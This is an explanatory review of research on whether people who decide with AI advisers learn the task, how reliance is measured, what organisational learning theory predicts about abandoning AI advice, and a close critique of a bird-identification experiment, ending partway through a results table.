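# Learning from AI while deciding with it, and the risk of giving up its advice too early

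## The question, the setting and the measures of reliance

In human-AI decision-making, a person and an AI system work as a team. The AI gives advice, and the person usually makes the final decision. Doctors work this way with software that flags suspicious areas on a scan, and loan officers with software that predicts who will default. Most researchers in the field study whether the advice improves the decisions. Fewer study whether people who make decisions with an AI for weeks learn the subject, and whether that learning changes how they use the advice.

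In an invented example, a novice reads chest scans with an AI adviser for a month. Working alone, the novice judges 11 scans in a set of 20 correctly at the start and 13 by the end, while the AI gets 15 right throughout. The novice has noticed the improvement, caught the AI in a few obvious mistakes, and begun to ignore its advice. Real trainees do learn from such systems. In a field experiment by He, Li and Puranam (2025), medical students diagnosed lung cancer. AI in training and AI assistance during diagnosis each raised accuracy, and accuracy was highest where students had both. Students who had trained with AI therefore still gained from its assistance during diagnosis.

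Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, set out two rival predictions about how learning affects a novice's use of AI advice. The first is that learning may make people better judges of the advice. Earlier work had found experts better than lay people at correcting an AI's errors, and learning brings a novice closer to expertise. People who have learned more may also recognise more accurately which cases are beyond them, and accept the AI's answer on those. The second is that learning may lead people to reject advice they still need, because they "might think they have learned enough to solve the task alone". Their experiment, which used photographs of birds, partly supported the first prediction.

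Both predictions can come true for the same person. A novice may get better at spotting wrong advice while also rejecting more of the right advice. Giving up the AI is not always a mistake, because a learner whose errors it can no longer correct loses nothing by ignoring it. The harm depends on how often the AI is still right when the person is wrong.

### Knowing the subject, knowing the AI and feeling competent

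Over the month, the novice has gained domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject itself, such as the fact that nodules with spiky edges are more often malignant. Gaining this knowledge while doing the task is called task-specific learning, and it shows in better decisions without the AI. The novice may also have learned about the AI, for example that it is right about three times in four and tends to miss small nodules near the chest wall. Researchers often call this a mental model of the AI. It helps the novice weigh the AI's advice, but it doesn't help when the AI is unavailable.

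*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) reports an experiment on house-price predictions built around this division. The paper uses "learning from the AI" for improvement in a person's independent decisions and "learning about the AI" for improvement in the weight the person gives to its advice. Different AI designs helped with each, which is a good reason to treat them separately.

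Perceived competence, how good people believe they are at the task, can rise without any gain in knowledge. He (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found that participants who overestimated their own performance tended to under-rely on the AI, rejecting correct advice that would have improved their decisions. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) suggests that underrating the AI can produce the same illusion of superiority as overrating oneself, and so may also lead to under-reliance, though the evidence for this is still thin.

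Such an illusion could easily arise during the novice's month. Catching the AI in three plain mistakes teaches the novice something about the AI. But if nobody confirms the diagnosis on the other scans, the novice learns nothing about the times when the AI was right and the novice was wrong. Outcome feedback, in which someone tells the person the correct answer after each decision, would fill that gap. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis and found outcome feedback in only 10 of them. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials and no practice beforehand, so most of these experiments did not observe anything close to a month of daily work.

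### First answer, advice, final answer

In the standard experiment, a person sees a case without any advice and gives a first answer. The AI's advice then appears, sometimes with an explanation, and the person keeps the first answer or changes it. The final answer counts as the team's decision. Psychologists developed this sequence, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between humans. It has also become the norm for studying AI advice. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used it. The sequence is useful because the first answer records what the person would have decided alone, so the experimenter can see what the advice changed.

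The sequence also alters the task, because people who have already worked through a case may respond to advice differently from people who see the advice straight away. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many workplaces show the case and the advice together (the concurrent set-up). If anchoring is strong, the sequential experiment will make people seem less willing to take advice than they are at work.

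For the novice there is a further difficulty. To say that someone has "stopped using" an AI can mean quite different things:

- **No longer consulting it.** The novice does not open the tool. The standard experiment cannot show this, because the advice appears on every case whether the person wants it or not. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make consultation an explicit assumption of their theory.
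- **Consulting it but discounting it.** The novice looks at the advice every time and gives it little weight. For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the person moves. Someone who first puts a nodule at 10 millimetres, sees an AI estimate of 14 and settles on 11 has given the advice a weight of 0.25.
- **Rejecting it on some cases.** The novice follows the AI on most scans and overrules it on a few, perhaps the small nodules near the chest wall.

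A skilled user may be right to reject the AI's advice selectively. Any of these behaviours could lower the rate of agreement with the AI, so agreement alone is not enough to tell whether learning has done harm.

### Counting right and wrong reliance

Reliance is the behavior of following the AI's advice in the final decision, and it varies in frequency and strength. Trust is an attitude, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available.

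If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be either right or wrong, there are eight possible combinations. The table compares the names that Schemmer and colleagues use with those in an older scheme, described by Raees and Papangelis, that ignores the first answer.

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | With the first answer | Without the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
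| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | Appropriate reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Over-reliance |
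| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Appropriate reliance |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows because there the AI only confirms the person's first answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they change it, something other than reliance has happened. Under the older scheme, even a novice who never looked at the advice would be credited with appropriate reliance on every scan that the novice and the AI both happened to get right.

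Two ratios summarise the rows that remain. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong:

RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

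Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose that at the end of the month the novice's 20 scans fall out as follows.

| Before the final answer | Scans | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 10 | 10 |
| Novice right, AI wrong | 3 | 3 |
| Novice wrong, AI right | 5 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |

RSR is 3 ÷ 3, or 1, and RAIR is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The novice rejected every piece of bad advice but also rejected four of the five good corrections. RSR alone would give the novice a perfect score because it doesn't count the rejected corrections.

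Real participants can also favour their own judgment over the advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on telling fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, people who saw advice without explanations had an RSR of about 72% and a RAIR of about 30%. The system was 86% accurate in general, but the experimenters picked reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, to have enough errors to study. Participants alone were right about 55% of the time, so ignoring its advice did little to lower their overall accuracy, although each refusal of right advice still counts as a failure under RAIR.

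Learning also complicates the ratios because it changes which cases they cover. The novice might be wrong and the AI right on seven scans at the start of the month, but on only five by the end. Each refusal of the AI's advice then lowers RAIR by 20 percentage points instead of 14, and the remaining scans are probably the harder ones. A lower RAIR after training could therefore reflect harder cases, a more stubborn novice, or both.

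### When the team beats both of its members

Complementary team performance means that the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) is an early study built around this test. The novice alone gets 13 scans right, the AI alone 15, and the team 14. The advice helped, but the clinic would have done better to use the AI's answers unedited. If the novice had accepted three of the five good corrections and still resisted the three bad ones, the team would have got 16 scans right and passed the test.

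Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on work with generative AI. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). On decision tasks, as opposed to creative ones, the AI alone did better on average than people alone. The studies vary a great deal and the second figure rests on a small subset, but when someone gives up an AI's advice on a decision task, the AI is more often than not the better performer.

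Schemmer and colleagues judge reliance over a whole task and call it appropriate when the team reaches complementary performance. Many other researchers apply the term case by case, to mean following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues object that this usage leads to contradictions. A team that performs better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone seems to follow the AI too little. Yet when experimenters count such a team's individual errors, they often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like following the AI too much.

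To fix this, they define reliance as the probability that the person goes with the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with what a fully rational decision-maker would do with the same information. They then split the lost performance into reliance loss, from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it on the wrong cases. The novice disagreed with the AI on eight scans and followed it on one of them. Someone who followed it only once could have got at most 14 right, so by this measure the novice's lost performance is all reliance loss. One would expect false confidence to increase reliance loss, and domain knowledge to reduce mostly discrimination loss.

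### Why following the AI more often is not better in itself

Deferring more would not necessarily make the novice more accurate, because accuracy also depends on which recommendations the novice follows. Schoeffer and colleagues show this with an example of ten yes-or-no decisions. The AI is right on seven of the ten, and the person follows it on seven. If those are the seven right recommendations, every final decision is correct. Each time the person follows a wrong recommendation in place of a right one, two more decisions are wrong, so accuracy drops to 80%, then 60%, then 40%, even though the person still follows the AI seven times. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of it at random can expect to be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for following all of it.

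Conversely, with the same AI, a person whose final accuracy is 70% could be following anywhere from 40% to 100% of its recommendations. If people rely on the AI less after a month of learning, their decisions may therefore be better or worse, depending on which recommendations they have begun to refuse.

### Why the test of learning must leave the AI out

The team's 14 correct scans are weak evidence of what the novice has learned, since the AI corrected one of them and might correct others on another day. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, argue that performance with assistance does not determine what a person carries forward, and that competence, reliance and self-monitoring can each change in a different direction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives an example. Over four weeks, participants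 readily used an AI's help to judge misinformation but did not learn the strategies for detecting it, and in the conversations they shifted from questioning towards agreeing.

Learning therefore has to be measured by unaided performance, meaning how well the person does without the AI. If a novice scores lower on the day the system is switched off than on the day before, that may only mean that a useful tool is missing, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues warn against reading such a drop as lost skill. It is better to compare an unaided test before the period of joint work with another after it, ideally alongside a group that practised without the AI, because people also improve through practice alone.

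In the bird experiment, Schemmer and colleagues measured learning as the difference between unaided test scores before and after advice. Participants classified eight images alone, then 16 with advice, and then took a second unaided test. The first answers people give during the advised cases are a less reliable measure of learning, because a person who expects advice in a few seconds has less reason to try hard. Perceived competence needs to be measured separately, for example by asking people how many cases they think they got right and comparing that with their true score.

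## What organisational learning theory predicts for people working with AI

Organisational learning theory is the study of how firms, hospitals and other organisations change what they do in response to experience. Its main texts are decades older than today's AI advisers, but several of the processes they describe apply to any learner who must choose between two ways of working. The novice with the chest scans must choose between reading a scan alone and reading it with the AI.

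### From experience to routine

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) argue that organisations learn by turning lessons from their history into routines. A routine is a settled way of doing things, such as a rule, a procedure or a technology, together with the beliefs that support it. Routines outlast the people who made them, so a nurse, for example, can follow a checklist without knowing about the accident that led to it.

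Organisations change their routines partly by trial and error, repeating what met a target and dropping what missed it, and partly by searching for better alternatives. Levitt and March note that organisations distinguish success from failure more sharply than degrees of either. March (1991) explains in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* that theorists usually assume people search less once their best known option is above the target. If the novice's supervisor expects 12 right answers out of 20, a score of 13 counts as success, and the novice has little reason to ask whether the AI would have scored 15.

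Levitt and March were writing about organisations, so applying their ideas to one person takes some care. They do compare the learning curves of factories with those of individuals and animals. In aircraft production before and during the Second World War, the labour cost of the *n*th airframe was roughly

cost of the *n*th = cost of the first × *n*^(−a)

where *a* is a constant that describes how fast the factory learns. If *a* is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost of an airframe by about a fifth. If *a* is 0.15, the cut is about a tenth, and the learning curve is flatter.

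People can also misread what caused an outcome yet feel strongly that they have learned something from it, which Levitt and March call superstitious learning. They add that technicians easily form mistaken beliefs of this kind about a new technology, citing a study of CT scanner operators. The novice could make the same mistake. On ten of the 20 scans the novice and the AI are both right, so ignoring the AI does no harm. Ten good results in a row may feel like proof that the advice is unnecessary, although following it would have given the same ten answers.

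### How knowledge is made, kept and passed on

Linda Argote's 1999 book, also called *Organizational Learning*, divides the subject into creating, retaining and transferring knowledge. AI advice could affect all of these.

Creating knowledge takes more than exposure to cases. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on a later paper by Argote and Ella Miron-Spektor to set out the steps. The learner attends to the relevant evidence, forms or recalls a rule, acts on it, sees the result, and revises the rule. Novices can skip forming or recalling a rule if they read the AI's verdict first, and they cannot see the result or revise the rule if they never hear the confirmed diagnosis.

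Knowledge retention depends on use. Levitt and March, citing early work by Argote and colleagues, say that organisations have trouble retrieving old knowledge they have stopped using. A department that leaves the easy scans to an AI may therefore lose some skill at reading them. AI has most to offer in knowledge transfer, since a system trained on thousands of past cases can pass on patterns that no single colleague has seen.

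### What an AI adviser can supply and what it can displace

Experiential learning comes from one's own attempts and their results, while vicarious learning comes from the experience of others. He and colleagues use this distinction to explain why AI advice sometimes helps people learn and sometimes doesn't.

AI displaces experiential learning when it gives a complete answer, especially before the person has tried. The person then has no need to search the image, weigh its features or choose a diagnosis. Mistakes also become rarer, and a mistake can show the person where the rule behind it fails. He and colleagues add that some systems also hide the evidence. If the AI doesn't show which features led to its diagnosis, the person cannot connect the two.

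People can learn vicariously from AI when it makes that connection visible. Beginners have trouble learning from practice because they don't yet know which features matter, and an AI that marks a suspicious nodule and gives the probability that it is malignant offers them a worked example. A learner who shares enough concepts with the source may be able to infer the reasoning without an explanation. This is mimetic learning, or learning by observation. Contact learning requires enough interaction to share beliefs that are hard to put into a label, which is easier with a colleague at the next desk than through a probability score.

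People who answer before they see the AI's advice make their own attempt and then get an example to compare it with, while people who see the advice together with the case may never make an attempt. Laboratory studies that use the standard answer-first format should therefore show more learning than workplaces that present the case and the advice together.

Vicarious learning has its own weaknesses. Levitt and March warn that when organisations pool experiences that are not independent, they tend to overestimate how much experience the result is based on, and part of what they learn repeats what they already knew. An AI trained on the diagnoses of a hospital's own radiologists could have this effect. If it agreed with a senior radiologist, it would seem to offer a second opinion but would partly be repeating the radiologist's own. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*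 (2025) uses simulations to examine a related danger, that learning from AI may reduce people's own ability to learn about the world.

Theorists also disagree about whether more accurate AI would help people learn. If people use the AI's labels as examples, higher accuracy should help. But the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which better recommendations give people less reason to make the effort to learn. Because that effort also adds to shared knowledge, shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. Both arguments could hold, because more accurate AI could give people better examples and less reason to study them.

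### The competency trap

Levitt and March point out that an organisation learns on two levels. It learns which procedure to use, and it gets better at the procedure it is using. The results therefore reflect how much practice the organisation has had as well as how good the procedure could be. This can lead to a competency trap:

1. An inferior procedure gives good results early on.
2. The organisation uses it more often and becomes more skilled at it.
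3. The better procedure gets little practice, so it gives disappointing results whenever someone tries it.
4. Those results make the inferior procedure look like the right choice, and the organisation goes on using it.

Their familiar examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine.

The same steps could keep a person from using an AI. Suppose the novice stops opening the tool after a few days, practises alone, and by the end of the month gets 13 scans out of 20 right. The novice then tries the AI again. On five scans the AI could correct the novice's mistake, and the novice accepts one of those corrections. On three scans the AI is wrong and the novice was right, and the novice accepts two of its errors. The score is 13 + 1 − 2, or 12, so on that day's results it is sensible to go back to working alone. With a month of practice at weighing the AI's advice, the novice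 might have accepted three corrections and no errors, and scored 16.

Levitt and March did not discuss a person who leaves an AI unused, so this application is an inference from their theory. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies the trap to a different problem in work with AI, in which an organisation writes down its established practices for AI agents to follow and risks becoming very efficient at practices that are not the best available.

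The inference also has a gap, because the trap requires a better method that takes practice, and copying the AI's answers takes none. The novice could score 15 immediately by copying them. The trap therefore works only if the novice doesn't know how accurate the AI is, or is unwilling or forbidden to copy it. Levitt and March also expect people to escape the trap when the other option is far better. People should therefore return to a much more accurate AI, provided they can see its results.

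According to Levitt and March, the risk also rises when organisations settle quickly on one of several procedures, and falls when they improve quickly at a new one. Early training in how to weigh AI advice should therefore help by shortening the period when the unfamiliar method gives poor results.

The reverse can also happen. Someone who uses the AI from the first day gets little practice at working alone, and may find the first unaided attempt discouraging. Competency traps can turn small early differences into lasting habits, so after a month, one of two equally able novices could be ignoring the AI while the other is unable to manage without it.

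### The hot stove effect

In the competency trap, the novice is right that working alone gives better results for now. People can also give up an AI because they are mistaken about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the process behind such mistakes the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too.

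Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that people keep choosing options they rate highly and avoid those they rate poorly. They discover when they have overrated an option because they go on using it, but if they underrate one, they stop using it and gain no experience that could correct them.

A small calculation shows how this could work with AI advice. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of cases, and each new user checks it on three cases and gives it up if it is wrong on two or more. About 16% of users will give it up through bad luck alone. The others keep using it, and their estimates settle near 75%. Those who left still think the AI is right a third of the time at best. The average estimate across all users is then about 68%, although everyone started with a fair sample and nobody was prejudiced against AI.

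Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative explanation for behaviour that others had attributed to traits such as risk aversion or unwillingness to change. Using it to explain why people reject AI advice is, again, an inference. If the inference is correct, some apparent dislike of algorithms may result from a few early errors.

Whether people regain faith in AI depends largely on what they see after losing it. In the standard experiment, a participant who gets outcome feedback can still see when the AI is right and revise a low opinion of it. A novice at work can stop using the tool and miss that evidence. Denrell's paper extends the theory to people who use the poorly rated option less often without abandoning it, so occasional use may not remove the bias either. Experiments that show everyone the advice and the correct answer would tend to understate this bias.

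### A group that learns too fast from its own rules

Behaviour that benefits one learner can harm a group. March (1991) separates exploitation, using and refining what one already knows, from exploration, trying things with uncertain results. Exploitation usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so learners gradually come to favour it. March built a simple simulation to show how this can harm an organisation.

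In the simulation, reality consists of 30 facts, each with a value of 1 or −1. Fifty people each hold a belief about every fact, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organisation also has a code, meaning its official set of beliefs, which starts out blank. Two things then happen in every round:

- **People learn from the code.** Wherever the code has a view that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability *p₁*.
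- **The code learns from people.** March takes the people who know more than the code does and compares their views with it. If *k* more of them disagree with the code than agree on some fact, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − *p₂*)^*k*. With *p₂* at 0.5 and *k* at 3, that is 87.5%.

Nobody in the model can check their beliefs against reality. People and the organisational code learn only from each other, and learning stops once they all hold the same beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

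Fast learners limit how much the code can improve, because it learns only from people who disagree with it. If *p₁* is 0.9, a belief that conflicts with the code has a 1% chance of lasting two rounds. If *p₁* is 0.1, it has an 81% chance, which gives the code time to adopt the belief if it is correct. March found that final knowledge was highest when the code learned quickly from people who learned slowly. At the same average speed, a mixture of fast and slow learners did better than a uniform group. Slow learners supplied most of the improvement but fast learners gained most from it, so individuals had no obvious reason to learn slowly.

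New staff can also supply variety. When people learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover made the code more accurate, even though recruits knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. Turnover mattered even more when reality kept changing. When each fact had a 2% chance of flipping in each round, the code eventually became no more accurate than chance without turnover. Replacing about a tenth of the people each round kept it moderately accurate.

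An AI adviser that a whole department uses resembles the code in some ways. If everyone quickly comes to agree with it, and its developer retrains it on the department's decisions, few disagreements remain for it to learn from. A stubborn novice would be less accurate but might be useful to the department later. But many AI advisers do not learn from their users, and one trained on biopsy results learns directly from outcomes, which March's code did not. The case for preserving disagreement is weaker for such a system.

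Some evidence suggests that people do converge on an AI's views. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies of corporate credit rating in which people's first estimates moved towards the AI's over three sessions and became more accurate, though people still partly held on to their first impressions. Three sessions are too few to show whether the gain in accuracy levels off as people's beliefs become alike. In He and colleagues' lung-scan experiments, AI assistance in training was associated with more shared errors than assistance during diagnosis.

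### Studies that add AI to the theory

The best field evidence comes from emergency departments in California. In *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*, Sundaresan and Guler (2025) followed departments that adopted clinical decision support systems, which recommend courses of action to staff. They compared each department with itself over time and added a statistical correction because departments choose whether to adopt. After adoption, a department's learning curve became flatter, meaning that the link between its accumulated experience and its mortality became significantly weaker.

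Sundaresan and Guler argue that the tools interfere with retaining and retrieving knowledge. They expected a stronger effect where cases are easier, because staff would rely more on the recommendations and lose more skill. They expected the same where cases vary less, because the tool would disrupt routines that are more rigid. They found evidence that the difficulty and variety of cases both affect the result.

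The curve can flatten without more patients dying or anyone losing skill. This could happen if a tool brings an inexperienced department up to a good standard at once, because later experience then has less left to improve. The finding fits the idea that AI displaces learning from experience, but confirming it would require a test of unaided performance.

In *AI-human learning systems* (2025), Edward Anderson, Patrick Figge and Kyle Lewis simulated how individual knowledge, a team's shared knowledge and an AI's knowledge affect one another over five years. Their model builds on earlier work with software engineering teams. Texas McCombs' *AI: Not Always a Team Player*, a summary from Anderson's business school, gives the results for a typical set of assumptions. Productivity rose to 12.5 times its starting level, began to fall after six months, and three years later was down to three times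 its starting level. AI had helped people specialise so much that they stopped understanding one another's work. After five weeks, the team was losing shared knowledge faster than it was building it.

Those multiples depend on the assumptions and do not come from real teams. The shape of the curve is more useful, because a study that ended after three months would have recorded only the improvement. The decline happened while everyone was still using the AI, so a comparison of individual decisions would miss this drawback of continued use.

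In the talk *The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Organizational Learning*, researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt ask what leads people to learn from a colleague or from an AI, concentrating on performance and trust. In related simulations, Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues gave each worker an AI assistant that learned alongside them. Organisations did best when the human and the assistant had equal influence on each other's learning. Hendriks, in *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning* (2025), adds that such assistants can reduce people's tendency to prefer familiar strategies to new and possibly better ones. An AI could thus help someone out of a competency trap, but only if the person listens to it. In Hendriks's laboratory experiment, teams consistently favoured their human members' expertise in the final decision and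 often passed over better solutions from AI agents. The experiment shows under-reliance on AI but does not show that learning caused it.

A more encouraging example comes from Sturm (2023), *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, which analysed records from a real trading operation where human traders worked with a system that learned from the results of its own trades. The traders and the system learned from each other and performed better together than either did alone. This is a single case, and traders see their results quickly and in money, whereas the novice reading scans may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis.

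The simulations differ on who should learn from whom. March's organisations did best when individuals learned slowly and the code learned quickly, while the Darmstadt organisations did best with equal influence. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulated a chain of decisions and got the best joint results when the AI built on the work of a high-performing human. When the human had performed poorly, the same AI carried the bad start forward. That result is a warning against applying the human-first design to novices, although continuing someone's work is different from giving them advice.

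### Predictions that experiments could test

- **Order of practice.** If the competency trap applies, people who practise alone first will later use the AI less than people who practise with it first, even when both groups are equally skilled and the AI is equally useful to them.
- **Early errors.** If the hot stove effect applies, people who happen to see the AI fail in their first few cases will use it less for a long time. The difference should last when they can leave the tool closed, and shrink when they see its advice and the correct answer on every case.
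- **Accuracy of the AI.** If people learn mainly from its examples, their unaided performance should rise with the AI's accuracy. If a better AI mainly removes the reason to make an effort, their unaided performance should fall.
- **Similarity between people.** March's model suggests that people who share an AI will come to make the same mistakes. The competency trap suggests that some will abandon it early and develop methods of their own, so differences within the group should grow.

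## The bird-identification experiment that tested learning and reliance together

Organisational learning theory gives reasons to expect both that learners will use AI advice better and that they will give it up too early. To find out which happens, an experiment must measure learning and reliance in the same people. Schemmer and colleagues ran one in April 2023 and presented it that year at the International Conference on Information Systems. As far as they knew, nobody had yet studied how an AI's explanations affect people's learning and how that learning affects their use of its advice.

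### The hypotheses

The researchers expected learning to raise RSR, the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong, because learning brings novices closer to experts.

Schemmer and colleagues also expected learning to improve RAIR, but this needed more justification because RAIR covers only cases that the person first got wrong. They expected learning to help partly by giving people a better sense of their own limits. A person might also learn a new pattern from the AI's explanation and use it to recognize that the advice was right in that same case.

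They also expected example images to teach people about the birds. Separately, the examples might help people understand the AI, which could raise RSR and RAIR even if nobody learned anything about birds. The paper's introduction mentions the danger that people would feel ready to work alone, but none of its hypotheses cover it.

### The birds, the AI and the procedure

Participants had to tell apart the American crow, the groove-billed ani, the shiny cowbird and the boat-tailed grackle. The photographs came from a standard research collection of 11,788 images covering 200 kinds of bird. In pilot studies people had relied heavily on colour, which was a poor guide, so the experimenters kept only the 216 photographs of these species in which the bird was black all over. The image-recognition network they trained on the task was 88% accurate.

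They recruited 100 people online and paid each £1.50, plus 5 pence for every correct decision. The participants were novices, as in 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Everyone went through the same steps:

1. A tutorial showed one labelled photograph of each species.
2. Participants classified 8 photographs alone. Guessing would get 2 of them right on average.
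3. They worked through 16 main cases in the usual order of first answer, advice and final answer. Nobody told them how accurate the AI was or whether any answer was right.
4. They classified another 8 photographs alone, and the change in score from the first test counted as learning.

The experimenters randomly assigned half the participants to a baseline group, which saw only a sentence naming the AI's choice. The other half also saw labelled example photographs. For both groups, the experimenters picked main cases so that the AI was right on half of them, as in the hotel-review experiment.

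### Why labelled examples can teach even when the AI is wrong

An example-based explanation supports a prediction by showing other cases. (A feature-based one would highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction.) The experiment used two kinds of example. Normative examples were random photographs of the species the AI predicted, which show what that species usually looks like. Comparative examples were the two photographs of the AI's second-ranked species that most resembled the bird being identified.

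The labels on the examples came from the original collection, so they were correct even when the AI's prediction was wrong, and participants could still learn from them. For example, the AI might answer "grackle" for a photograph of a crow. The participant then sees correctly labelled grackles and, if the AI ranked the crow second, two correctly labelled crows. The participant may notice that the grackles have much longer tails than the bird in the photograph, reject the advice, and remember the difference.

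The baseline group had no such link to the truth, so anyone who treated the AI's answers as labels was learning from a source that was wrong half the time. Schemmer and colleagues thought it almost impossible to learn anything from the AI under those conditions.

Labelled examples have limits too. They don't reveal the species of the bird in question, and if the AI ranks the true species third, neither set of examples includes that species. They also depend on somebody having labelled the old cases correctly, which is easier for crows than for many medical scans.

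### What happened to learning and reliance

| | AI's answer only | With labelled examples | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 48 | 46 | |
| First test, out of 8 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 0.43 |
| Learning, in images | −0.19 | +0.63 | 0.04 |
| RSR | 64.9% | 74.6% | not significant |
| RAIR | 57.8% | 66.0% | not significant |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. The group with examples improved by about 8 percentage points, while the baseline group's small decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

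The examples seem to have taught people a little. The two groups' second-test scores work out to about 4.35 and 4.89, a gap of about half a photograph. About a third of the difference in learning comes from the examples group starting slightly lower.

The result is also fragile. Schemmer and colleagues excluded six participants: one who failed a check, four who got nothing right on the first test, and one in the examples group whose score fell by five. Adding that last person back, using the published means and standard deviations, lowers the examples group's gain to about 0.51 and raises p to about 0.09. Adding back the four who scored zero might lower p again, since their scores could not have fallen and most of them seem to have been in the examples group. Still, the experiment needs repeating because one participant changes the result this much.

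The experiment cannot show that the examples worked as explanations, either. Participants who saw them spent an average of 12 minutes 36 seconds on the study, compared with 9 minutes in the baseline group, and looked at dozens of extra labelled birds. They might have learned as much from the same photographs without the AI, but the experiment had no third group to test this.

RSR and RAIR were both higher with examples, but the uncertainty is large. Based on the published figures, the 95% confidence intervals for the differences run from about −2 to +21 percentage points for RSR and from about −7 to +23 for RAIR. The intervals are wide partly because each person contributed so few cases. For example, someone who was right on half of the eight wrong-advice cases had an RSR based on four decisions, each worth 25 points.

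### What the path model adds

Schemmer and colleagues then fitted a path model, a set of regressions estimated together. Each path is a number that measures how strongly one variable predicts another when the other predictors are held fixed. In their model, the examples could affect RSR and RAIR directly or through learning, and the model controlled for the first test score.

Examples predicted a learning gain 0.68 images larger. Each additional image of learning was associated with an RSR about 5 percentage points higher, and this association was clearly significant. Multiplying the two estimates suggests that the examples raised RSR by about 3 percentage points through learning. Learning did not predict RAIR in the group as a whole, and the examples had no significant direct effect on either ratio.

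This appears to support half of the optimistic prediction, that people who learn get better at rejecting wrong advice, but the measure of learning is weak. Learning was measured as the difference between scores on two eight-image tests. If someone has a 57% chance of getting each photograph right and learns nothing, luck alone gives that difference a standard deviation of about 2. The observed standard deviation was 1.9 in both groups, so most of the variation in measured learning between individuals could be luck.

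People who did well on the first test tended to show less learning. Schemmer and colleagues describe the effect of initial knowledge on learning as positive, but their figures are consistent only if it is negative, at about −0.5 images for each extra image identified correctly on the first test. We would expect a negative effect if some high first scores were partly luck, because such scores tend to drop on a later test.

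This changes what the path from learning to RSR means. If two people each get 4 right on the first test, and one later gets 6 while the other gets 4 again, the model counts the first person's two extra correct answers as learning. That person may have learned, or may have known the birds better all along and had a bad first test. Either way, they would probably be surer of a right answer and keep it when the AI disagreed. The result is good evidence that people who know the subject resist wrong advice, but much weaker evidence that gaining knowledge during the task made them do so.

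There is also a problem with the model's reported fit. Schemmer and colleagues call it excellent, and three of their four measures support this. The fourth, the standardised root mean squared residual (SRMR), measures how far the correlations in the data are from those the model implies. It should be below 0.08 by the criterion they cite, but they report 4.06 without comment. Correlations only run from −1 to 1, so this value is more likely to be a misprint or a software error than a true measure of fit. The three good values are not very reassuring, because a model that connects almost every pair of its five variables is unlikely to fit badly.

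### Higher learning scores and lower reliance

Schemmer and colleagues were surprised to find no link between learning and RAIR, so they fitted the model again for each group separately. This part of the experiment bears most directly on the risk of giving up AI advice too early.

| Change for each extra image of learning | AI's answer only | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| RSR | +0.08 (p < 0.01) | +0.04 (p = 0.14) |
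| RAIR | −0.06 (p = 0.08) | +0.05 (p = 0.05) |
| Share of advice followed | −0.03 (p = 0.02) | about 0 (p = 0.96) |

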